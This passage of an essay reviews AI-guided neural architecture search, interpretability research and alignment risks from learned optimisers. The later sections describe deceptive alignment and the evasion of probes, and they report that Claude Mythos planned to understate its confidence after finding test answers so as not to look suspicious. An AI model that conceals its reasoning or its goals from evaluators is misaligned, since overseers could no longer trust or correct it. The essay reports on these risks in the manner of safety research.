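The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet, read prompts at 52% to 59% of its speed, and needed 42% to 99% more peak memory. In the time the slowest finalist takes to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could train on about 22 billion. Some or all of the 0.97 points might disappear if both designs were given the same training time instead of the same text. The slowdown matters because the main purpose of linear attention is to save computation.

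Some of the search's findings carried over to other designs. ASI-ARCH summarised the patterns in its best DeltaNet variants as general rules, then applied those rules to three other architecture families at 340 million parameters. Average scores rose by 2.05 points in GLA, the family most like DeltaNet, by 0.35 in Mamba2 and by 0.14 in HGRN2.

Liu and colleagues also traced where the ideas behind the designs came from:

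| Source of the ideas | All designs | Best designs |
|---|---|---|
| Human research literature | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| ASI-ARCH's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Neither | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The best designs drew more on the system's own experiments and less on ideas that came from neither source. They mostly combined familiar parts, especially convolutions and gates (which control how much of a signal passes through), and rarely used unusual ones, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

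The first version of the paper, from July 2025, made much larger claims, which a later revision dropped. It called ASI-ARCH the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research and compared the system's designs to an AlphaGo move that had surprised expert players. It announced a "scaling law for scientific discovery" because the number of successful designs rose linearly with the computing used.

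The straight line was weak evidence anyway, because any search that succeeds at a steady rate produces one, even if its thousandth success is no better than its tenth. The line shows that ASI-ARCH kept finding designs that beat DeltaNet, but not that discovery speeds up or that the designs keep improving.

The revision adds a more useful test, in which ASI-ARCH and OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve, each made 120 attempts with the same language model. ASI-ARCH produced a valid design in 37.4% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, and its best design cut the loss by 6.4%, compared with 0.9% for OpenEvolve's best. So the way a search uses a language model matters a great deal. The test doesn't separate the effect of the research notes from the effects of other parts, such as the repair of broken code. Xu and colleagues found that notes of this kind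 mainly speed up the early rounds. But a search without them still benefits from the literature, because the language model was trained on it.

### Where the language model stalls

AgentNAS, built by Jeong and colleagues, keeps the language model's contribution separate from the search's. In the first phase, a language model proposes networks, receives their scores and proposes more, for up to 160 trials. In the second, it divides the best network into slots and writes several alternatives for each. In the third, a conventional evolutionary algorithm searches for the best combination of alternatives, again for up to 160 trials.

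Making every operation replaceable had produced the 10^90 combinations mentioned earlier, so Jeong and colleagues had the model write larger parts that already worked as units.

AgentNAS got the best result on 11 of 17 tasks when compared with published results, including those of networks that experts had designed for particular tasks. The language model's own network beat the best published result on ten tasks before any conventional search. In seven of the tasks, the model wasn't told what the data represented, and it identified the subject in only one of them, where the data came from chess games. It therefore can't have simply recalled the standard network for each task.

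The training recipe explains only part of this success. When Jeong and colleagues retrained the AgentNAS networks with the recipe from einspace, the grammar-based search, the AgentNAS networks still beat the einspace networks on four of six tasks.

The language model improved its designs quickly at first and then stalled. Jeong and colleagues suggest it stalled because it samples each proposal afresh in light of earlier results and doesn't systematically test how different choices combine, whereas conventional search does. With several combinations of task and language model, switching to conventional search after the stall produced a better network than using the same number of trials for more proposals from the language model.

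But the extra gain wasn't reliable. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times on six tasks. Conventional search produced a statistically significant improvement on three of them, while the average test result got slightly worse on the other three.

Their most revealing comparison used random search, which has no knowledge of its own, in two different search spaces. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

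| Task | Space from einspace's general grammar, 1,000 trials | Space written by a language model, 160 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which language words came from | 12.99% | 0.46% |
| Classify tiled photographs | 69.10% | 11.28% |
| Predict the result of a chess game | 38.54% | 33.51% |

The second column understates the total effort, because the language model had already used up to 160 trials to find the network on which it based its search space. Even so, the same blind method did far better with fewer trials once a language model had chosen the options. Evolutionary search and random search each won on three of six tasks within that space. This matches the main lesson of conventional NAS, where the choice of search space mattered more than the search method. Experts used to spend a long time designing the space, but a language model can now do it.

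Weaker language models sometimes wrote alternatives that didn't work at this step. The tasks were small, and each network had to fit on one older graphics chip, so the results don't show that AgentNAS could design a leading language model.

### Rearranging parts and inventing them

Other groups have tested guided search directly on language models. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced two systems. In one, AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange known building blocks into new architectures. The agents tested candidates with millions of parameters, and the researchers enlarged the best ones to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion.

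This produced 14 architectures, some based on the transformer alone and others combining transformer and Mamba parts. At 1 billion parameters, they consistently outperformed the architecture of Llama 3.2, a transformer from Meta. The best transformer-based design improved accuracy by 2.4%, and the best mixture by 3.8%.

The second system, AIRA-Design, used 20 agents to write new attention mechanisms for long texts. On two standard tests, matching documents and classifying text, their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results. The agents did better than people when they rearranged existing parts, but slightly worse when they wrote a new one. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the pattern fits what ASI-ARCH's best designs had in common.

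The company Recursive works on a wider range of changes. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, checks the results for cheating and decides what to try next. In one test, the system had to train the best small language model it could in five minutes on a single GPU. Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had already worked together on this problem. Recursive's system lowered their best error from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Their solution needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to reach an earlier benchmark result.

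It also cut the time needed to train a small model to a fixed standard from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. On a set of 235 GPU programs, it closed 18% of the remaining gap to an estimate of the best possible performance.

Recursive also gave the system a much worse starting point, a plain transformer with a standard learning algorithm. The error fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's solution. The best solutions combined changes to the architecture, the learning algorithm, the training schedule and the software settings, and no single idea was decisive. Recursive acknowledges that the underlying language models may already have learned many of these techniques in training, so the system may not have discovered years of improvements independently.

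### 153 attempts at the same problem

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tried to measure how inventive language models are. The company gave 18 of them a script that trains a small language model with 124 million parameters, and asked them to reach a fixed error in as few training steps as possible. The starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The agents had eight GPUs and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than eight days.

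Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920 steps, which closed 54%. Most of the successful changes were to the learning algorithm.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found the same good ideas, which resembled ones in the literature. Their results differed because of how they ran experiments. Weaker models rejected an idea after a single unlucky trial or because of a bug in their own code. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests, retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed, and removed parts that had stopped helping. In one late success, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes in which each change was harmful alone but the two were useful together.

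A score-driven random search would usually miss such pairs because it would drop the first change before trying the second. A language model can propose both at once if it infers that they belong together. Guided search has this advantage even when neither change is new.

Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty, but couldn't tell whether the models or the test caused it. A test that rewards every small reduction in training steps favours reliable tweaks over new approaches that start out worse. The company found that the models became slightly more creative when they couldn't look up papers, which suggests that looking up known answers can narrow a search.

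### Changing how a model learns

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, tested whether agents can improve training algorithms. They chose ten research projects, each with a different type of algorithm, and gave an agent four hours on one GPU to rewrite the code. They then ran the new code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and measured the result with a test the agent had never had access to. On their scale, the project's existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1.0. For anything better than the existing algorithm, the formula is:

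score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (improvement over the existing algorithm ÷ largest possible improvement)

Six AI systems averaged 0.166 across 290 attempts, and the best system averaged 0.250. In 124 of the attempts, the project ended up with something worse than it had before.

These scores look too low because the optimum is often unreachable. In one project, a score of 1.0 would require a language model to predict every word of a text with certainty, which no model could do. The number of attempts that made things worse is a clearer sign of weakness.

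Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each agent had changed. Of 263 submissions with a clear change, 141 changed only things like training time, the learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by using a different measure of error. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Part of the difference may be because stronger systems made such changes more often.

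The most successful changes often redefined the problem. In one project, a model trained with reinforcement learning to solve puzzles solved 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents instead generated many puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to copy those moves, which raised the success rate to 100%. This took some insight into the task, but it works only when a program can already find the best move, and nobody has such a program for general intelligence.

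### Inside the leading labs

Much less is known about guided search at the companies with the most computing power. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) covers a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working on self-improving AI, and calls such an inside look rare.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 with an index of how well the model can help improve AI. The tasks include finding faults in research systems, improving training recipes, running experiments and helping to improve another model. *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an overview from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网, reports that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or how it weights them, so the score doesn't show what share of a researcher's work the model can do.

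Some of the companies' tests are small. Prime Intellect notes that Anthropic has its models optimise a network using only CPUs, while OpenAI uses a version of the small training contest that runs on one GPU for less than a day. These tests measure progress from one model to the next, but they are probably a poor guide to what the companies' own research agents do with thousands of chips.

There is also some evidence of practical use. Xu and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved the scheduling of work in data centres and the code for computing attention. According to 虎嗅网, Google has said that agents running in long loops helped refine its next model. None of these disclosures describes a company using a new architecture found by search in a leading model. But a company would have good commercial reasons to keep such an architecture secret, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence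 that this hasn't happened.

It is also unclear whether this work speeds itself up. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the published research and concludes that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making further ones, but it finds no study establishing that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

### Replacing insight or spending it

ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments. If each had shown only whether a design was better or worse, together they would have supplied 1,773 bits, equivalent to about 220 characters of text. The code for a new attention layer usually takes thousands of characters. ASI-ARCH also used detailed results and error logs, which contain much more information, but most of what went into each design must still have come from the language model and the research notes.

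In Achille and Soatto's formula, a language model is a very large store of information that can shorten a search. Nearly all of that information comes from people, so in this sense today's guided searches mostly rely on insight that researchers have already gained.

Recombining published ideas can still be very productive. Most of these ideas were tested in only one setting, and many combinations have never been tried. A system that runs experiments continuously can work through those combinations faster than a human team. The results from AIRA-Compose and Recursive suggest that people had missed substantial improvements.

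Guided search also produces some new insights. More than a third of ASI-ARCH's ideas came from its own experiments, and the share was higher among the best designs. If later searches start with those findings, knowledge accumulates without further human research. This is close to Solomonoff's proposal that a machine should build new solutions from its old ones.

The low share of wholly new ideas is hard to interpret, because nobody has analysed human designs in the same way. The transformer relied on attention, which other researchers had used for translation three years earlier, and on several other known techniques. Its inventors' main step was to recognise how much they could leave out. A guided search might make a similar step by recombining existing ideas, but no published search has yet found anything as important. Those searches also used models from mid-2026 or earlier, and the gap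 between Fable 5 and the weaker models suggests that better models will make better researchers.

None of this supports the claim that brute-force search can produce general intelligence without understanding. The guidance comes from language models, which exist because people designed the transformer and wrote the training text. A defender of search could more plausibly argue that people may already have supplied enough insight for automated research to find the rest.

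### Whether small wins survive at full size

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks. By the usual rule, training one of ASI-ARCH's finalists took about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, a thousand times as much as training one of its small candidates, so some of its gains did persist through a large increase in compute. But training Grok 4 took about four million times as much compute as training a finalist. Recursive's five-minute training runs are smaller still, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the methods its agents found would scale up or be useful in real training.

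Primer's squared activation lasted, but most proposed changes to the transformer did not. Guided search may well follow the same pattern, producing a few changes that last and many that help only under the conditions in which they were tested.

Guided search does make better tests affordable, because it needs far fewer candidates than blind search. A company could give each candidate a thousandth of the computing that Grok 4 took, or 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is somewhat more than GPT-3 took in 2020, and enough for a network to show many of the abilities that a 20-million-parameter model lacks. At that size, a search as long as ASI-ARCH's would need:

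1,773 × 5 × 10^23 FLOP ≈ 9 × 10^26 FLOP

This is less than twice the computing used for Grok 4, and the 700,000-chip data centre described earlier could do it in about five weeks. A blind search with a million candidates of the same size would take that data centre more than 50 years. Researchers have also extrapolated across the remaining factor of a thousand before, when they predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from much smaller runs. But they already understood that model's design, and an unfamiliar architecture could behave differently as it grows.

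## Whether anyone would understand the result

If a new architecture did behave differently as it grew, people might not know why the design worked, how the trained system computed its answers, or what it would do in new situations. Ordinary AI development already leaves large gaps in all three kinds of understanding, and a search could widen some more than others.

### A circuit without a designer

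The best-known case of a search producing something its makers couldn't explain is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the circuit, which had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. Its output had to stay at five volts during one tone and at zero during the other.

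Thompson used a chip on which a computer can set what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. He used only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 4,096 cells. Describing an arrangement of these 100 cells took 1,800 bits, which allows about 10^542 different circuits. Telling the tones apart is easy with a clock, but the circuit had none. Its cells react in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones go up and down, and many people thought such a circuit couldn't do the task.

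The search started with 50 random circuits, none of which showed any ability at the task. A program loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two kinds of tone. The program then bred the next generation mainly from the better circuits, recombining and mutating their bits. After about 4,100 generations, or roughly 200,000 trials, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

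Engineers had built the cells to switch cleanly between on and off. The score didn't require clean switching, and the evolving circuits also used the voltages in between. Thompson wrote that some of the signals partway through the run "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and kept every change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit worse, in one case severely. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

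The circuit was also sensitive to its surroundings. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although a hundred more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. It also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

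Analysts later explained much of this, but not all. While the input voltage was high, the circuit was completely inactive. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the voltage dropped, it responded correctly to how long the voltage had been high. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could do the same. The analysts worked out how the circuit amplified a tiny difference in its starting state into a steady output, and how the disconnected cells adjusted the delays on nearby wires. They never identified what stored the length of time the voltage had been high. Their best guess was a slow build-up or loss of electric charge somewhere in the chip.

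Even without understanding the circuit's timing, they could still judge whether it might suddenly fail after working for months. The whole circuit reset to the same state every time the input went high, so a slowly developing fault was very unlikely.

Thompson thought that engineers keep their designs understandable by dividing them into parts and restricting how the parts interact. Evolution selects designs only by how the whole behaves, so it doesn't need these restrictions.

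A search over neural networks has less opportunity to exploit stray physical effects, because its candidates are programs, and digital chips all run the same program in nearly the same way. But it can exploit errors in the software or the test, such as one that gives a network access to the word it should predict. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the revised account of ASI-ARCH, describes a check for this error. The check changes the later words of a text and confirms that the network's internal states for the earlier words stay the same.

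### Strange designs that people can test

NASA used evolutionary algorithms to design an antenna for its three Space Technology 5 satellites. Hornby, Lohn and Linden ran two, one that built each antenna from a branching set of instructions and one that adjusted a list of numbers. The results looked like bent paperclips, according to SpaceRef's *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*. The best antenna from each algorithm outperformed the contractor's, which Lohn, Hornby and colleagues describe as a quadrifilar helix, a standard design of four wires wound in a spiral.

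The satellites' planned orbit then changed, and so did the antenna requirements. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the algorithms needed only minimal changes to handle the new ones. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006.

Nobody had to explain why those bends worked well, because physicists know the equations for radio waves around any piece of wire, and engineers could measure the signal in every direction that mattered. An antenna also has a short list of requirements, while general intelligence does not, because much of its value lies in handling situations that nobody thought to test.

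A surprising design can be based on a familiar idea. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a processor that the company's AI agents designed around interaction nets, a model of computation published in 1990. In this model, a program is a network of nodes, and the computer runs it by repeatedly replacing connected pairs. Each replacement affects only a small part of the network, so many can happen at once without interfering.

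Architect Labs reports that Frostbite delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core, averaged over 25 small workloads, including 15 held back until the final evaluation. The company was surprised to find features that people would have struggled to design. The agents began by studying research papers and wrote a 141-page proposal, so the company's description of the project as having "zero architectural priors" is hard to accept. But starting from research papers makes the chip easier to study than Thompson's circuit, because its engineers could use existing theory to examine the unexpected features.

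### Readable plans

The architectures that language models propose are code, built mostly from parts that specialists already know. This makes them more like Frostbite than like Thompson's circuit.

A specialist could follow the design of either PathGateFusionNet or FusionGatedFIRNet, two of ASI-ARCH's five finalists, in an afternoon. PathGateFusionNet first sets how much information to copy directly and how much to process in context. It then divides the share processed in context among a short-range path, a long-range path and the original DeltaNet mechanism. FusionGatedFIRNet has a separate gate for each path, so local and long-range paths can both stay fully open.

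It is harder to find out why a design works. The language model that proposes a design also gives a motivation for it, but the design may succeed for a different reason, such as being easier to train. ASI-ARCH collects some evidence about the reasons by comparing designs that differ in only a few components. These comparisons are weaker evidence than removing one component at a time under controlled conditions, but they give people more than a list of the best designs. A blind search also produces comparisons, but it proposes no reasons to test.

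People often can't explain why their own designs work either. When the Google researcher Noam Shazeer introduced several variants of a transformer component in 2020, he offered no explanation for their success and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Most leading open language models now use one of them, SwiGLU. In this first sense, guided search would probably make understanding only slightly worse, at least while it recombines known parts.

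### Weights that nobody wrote

Someone who understood every line of PathGateFusionNet's code still wouldn't know how a trained copy answers a question, because the answer depends on weights that training sets. The same is true of hand-designed networks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a survey of research on the problem, describes language models as "grown, not built". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

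If hand-designed networks are already opaque, a search wouldn't be the original cause of the opacity, but it could make networks harder to study. How much harder depends on how well researchers can interpret today's networks, and in late 2026 they disagree sharply about that.

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. Its early researchers looked at individual neurons, hoping to find ones that stood for single concepts. A neuron is a unit that combines many inputs into one number. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

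The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. In 2023, researchers had some success separating the concepts by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. But according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams then got different maps of the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

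### The dispute over clean neurons

Nick Cammarata helped to establish the view that neurons are tangled, but now thinks it was largely a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons have an understandable job. A neuron that looks like a jumble often represents one idea that has grown offshoots. For example, a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

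In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Critics think Cammarata has overstated the case. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall picture, and objected that it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already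 Clean'* (2026). Cammarata accepts that the work is not a full solution.

His 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right, because his figure is the share of neurons that people can label and Hilton's is the share of the whole computation that they can explain.

Labels can also mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods give plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

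A good safeguard is to check whether an explanation predicts anything. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, reports such tests on a newer Qwen model. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the model's neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong responses with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

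Two other studies from November 2026 partly support Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a question about the Gospels, but in both cases it made the model more likely to write "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition occurs not in these neurons but in the shared stream of information that passes from layer to layer, where there is more need for compression.

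Even if every neuron has a clear label, a model may use too many of them for anyone to follow. Tigges and colleagues found that their model's prediction error rose by 2.9% when they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron responses they studied. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token, and the largest needed about 286,000. Labels for all of those wouldn't explain how they combine to produce the next word.

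Partial knowledge of neurons is already useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped auditors discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, though neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for that purpose. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work, while acknowledging that some researchers have turned to more practical aims. Nobody has yet come close to fully understanding a leading model.

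### Reasoning that leaves no text

All of these results come from familiar kinds of network. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of Goodfire's methods to carry over to other models, but perhaps not to fully recurrent ones, which feed their internal state back into themselves at each step. Outsiders also can't tell whether the methods work on the leading companies' secret architectures.

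Recurrence matters because today's models do much of their long reasoning in words that people can read. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it writes the next token. A longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. A recurrent network could run for thousands of steps without writing anything.

A search that scored only performance might well favour this, since an internal state can hold far more information than a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most:

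log2(100,000) ≈ 17 bits

An internal state of 5,000 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, can hold 80,000 bits. A network wouldn't use all of them, but even a small fraction would be more than it could write down.

There are also reasons to expect a search to keep the text. Models learn much about reasoning from human writing, and fully recurrent networks are slow to train because their steps must run one after another. To save computing, ASI-ARCH stopped any candidate that took more than twice as long to train as DeltaNet, and a rule like that would eliminate many recurrent designs.

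A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of its thinking. Astral Codex Ten describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos accidentally found the answers. A second model, trained to translate internal activity into English, reported that Mythos planned to give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious". The second model drew this from Mythos's internal activity, not from anything Mythos had written.

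Researchers can also trace some shorter steps. When a model is asked to name the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, a method called the Jacobian lens can detect "France" inside the model before it answers "the euro". If researchers replace that internal concept with "China", the answer changes to China's currency. So hidden reasoning can be at least partly readable. But the translating model is itself opaque and tends to produce guesses when it lacks the information, and researchers would have to test both methods again on any new architecture.

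### Behaviour outside the tests

A search selects designs that behave well under its test conditions and provides no direct evidence about how they behave under other conditions. Thompson's circuit worked at the temperatures it had evolved in and failed just beyond them. To address this, he proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He hoped this would make general solutions easier to evolve than specialised ones, but acknowledged that no set of tests could cover every combination of conditions.

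For a new AI architecture, the conditions would include unfamiliar requests, long tasks and opportunities to cheat. Developers can't test all of those for a transformer either, but they have years of experience with how transformers fail. Some of that experience would carry over to a variant with different gates, because much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data. Less would carry over to a system with a different learning algorithm that kept changing after release. A radical search would probably damage this third kind of understanding most, even if the winning code were short and clear.

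### Selecting for legibility

People could make legibility part of the fitness function:

fitness = performance + λ × legibility

Here λ is how much performance the people running the search would give up for each unit of legibility. ASI-ARCH already did something similar by having a language model rate designs partly on complexity and elegance. After about 900 experiments, further gains in performance barely changed the other parts of the score, so the model's ratings had more influence on the total. Those ratings kept rising until the end. The designs may have become cleaner, or the search may have found features that the model rates highly, and the ratings alone can't show which happened.

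However, the judge rated the plan, and we would need a different measure to tell whether the weights can be understood. One option is to train each candidate, describe a sample of its neurons, and score how well the descriptions predict the neurons' responses, as Goodfire did. This would add computation to every trial.

Some evidence suggests that architecture affects how readable a network's weights become. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the image network with the cat-and-car neuron, at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved network. The improvements were intended to help deep layers learn, and the interpretability was a side effect. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that researchers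 can often train models in ways that make them easier to interpret, but calls the work a "very ambitious bet" with a long way to go before it explains the most powerful models.

Any measure of legibility could also reward the wrong thing. Thompson had to calibrate his score carefully because the search otherwise got stuck on circuits that earned points by merely copying the input to the output. Similarly, developers can use a probe, which detects a particular concept inside a network, and penalise the network whenever the probe finds that concept. Astral Codex Ten explains that training can then move the concept to where the probe doesn't detect it. In an architecture search, the candidates might develop a few thousand legible neurons that satisfy the test while the important computation happens elsewhere.

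The pressure to do this would be weaker than in ordinary training, which adjusts every weight in response to the penalty. Choosing the best of a thousand architectures provides only about ten bits of information. Researchers could also check the winners with a second measure of legibility that isn't part of the score. They would have to repeat the check at full size, because a network that people can follow when it is small may use twenty times as many neurons for each word when it is scaled up.

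## What this means for alignment

An opaque system could still be safe if it reliably pursued what people want. Alignment is the problem of building systems that do this. A search makes alignment harder because it selects systems by how they behave during the search, when systems with very different aims can behave identically.

Thompson's circuit made mistakes when it got too cold. In unfamiliar conditions, a generally intelligent system might instead keep planning and acting just as competently, but toward a goal its makers never intended.

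### How a search could produce a system with its own aims

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how this could happen. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through options, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. For example, a chess program that compares thousands of possible moves is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

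Training is also an optimiser, since it searches for weights that reduce the error. Many of the networks it produces may only apply rules of thumb. But if planning helps with the task, training could produce a network that makes plans and compares them, which would itself be an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of learned optimiser a mesa-optimiser. Nobody writes its objective, even though people choose the score that training uses.

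In simplified form, the two searches are:

training chooses the weights whose behaviour maximises O_train

the network chooses the behaviour that maximises O_learned

The objective a network learns affects its training score only through the network's behaviour. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour in training, they get the same score, so selecting networks by score doesn't favour the intended objective.

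Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would get a perfect score either way. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, a program that had learned to look for red things would skilfully find its way to a red object instead of the door.

They also use evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and it produced brains that make plans, but few people plan to spread their genes as widely as possible. People want food, company and sex, and want to avoid pain. These wants usually led our ancestors to have more descendants, but people today can satisfy them and still choose not to have children.

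Substitutes such as avoiding pain are easier to evolve than the real objective of spreading genes. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who feels pain knows at once that the injury is bad. Early humans also had no way to learn that genes existed, so they would have needed an inborn concept of genes to pursue that objective. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an illustration and don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny.

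### Why a search for general intelligence might favour planners

A network that plans costs more to find than one that follows fixed rules, but it can handle more situations. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model of this trade-off, measuring search in bits, each of which halves the remaining options:

search applied to each task = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

P is the total amount of search that training can do, and N is the number of tasks, each of which needs a different solution. The network itself does x bits of search on each task, and f(x) is the amount of search training must do to produce a network that can do this.

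Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and it takes 400 of them to produce a planning network that does 20 bits of search per task. With ten tasks, fixed rules get 100 bits per task, while the planning network gets 60 + 20 = 80. With 1,000 tasks, fixed rules get one bit per task and the planning network gets 20.6. General intelligence involves an enormous number of tasks, so this model predicts that a search for it would favour learned optimisers. The model leaves out a lot, including how much different tasks have in common.

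Searching over architectures may add to this pressure. DNA can't list every connection in a brain, so evolution had to find a compact recipe for building one. Ordinary training sets the weights directly, so it doesn't face this limit. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a search over architectures might, because it needs a single recipe that works for every problem. A general method of planning is a compact way to produce many complicated behaviours.

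They also expect networks with memory, such as recurrent ones, to become learned optimisers more easily. Limiting computing time would make learned optimisers less likely, but it could also favour simple substitute goals in any that did appear.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were certain that existing systems didn't contain dangerous learned optimisers. Today's language models can write out several plans and choose between them, so the ability to search is no longer hypothetical. It's much less clear whether a stable objective guides that search.

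Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment. A capable learned optimiser might understand how training selects networks and behave well so that training leaves its own objective unchanged. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the system would pass them.

### Whether evolution is the right comparison

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that human evolution is poor evidence about what trained systems will want. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and its sense of reward, and each person then learned values from experience. Like Byrnes, Pope therefore compares an AI system's training to a person's lifetime of learning.

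There are also billions of people to learn from, while the human species evolved only once. Pope initially gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking on this question and evolution about 4%. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

Pope also thinks evolution had almost no chance of making people value genetic fitness. Selection acts on differences between individuals, and none of our ancestors had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could have valued it more than others. An AI system trained on human writing encounters the concepts its developers care about, which removes this obstacle.

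Pope also argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that ancestral and modern people resemble two separate training runs, because modern people never went through ancestral training. They grew up in the modern world and learned from its rewards. He therefore rejects the common view that the change from ancestral to modern life shows a system behaving one way in training and another way in use.

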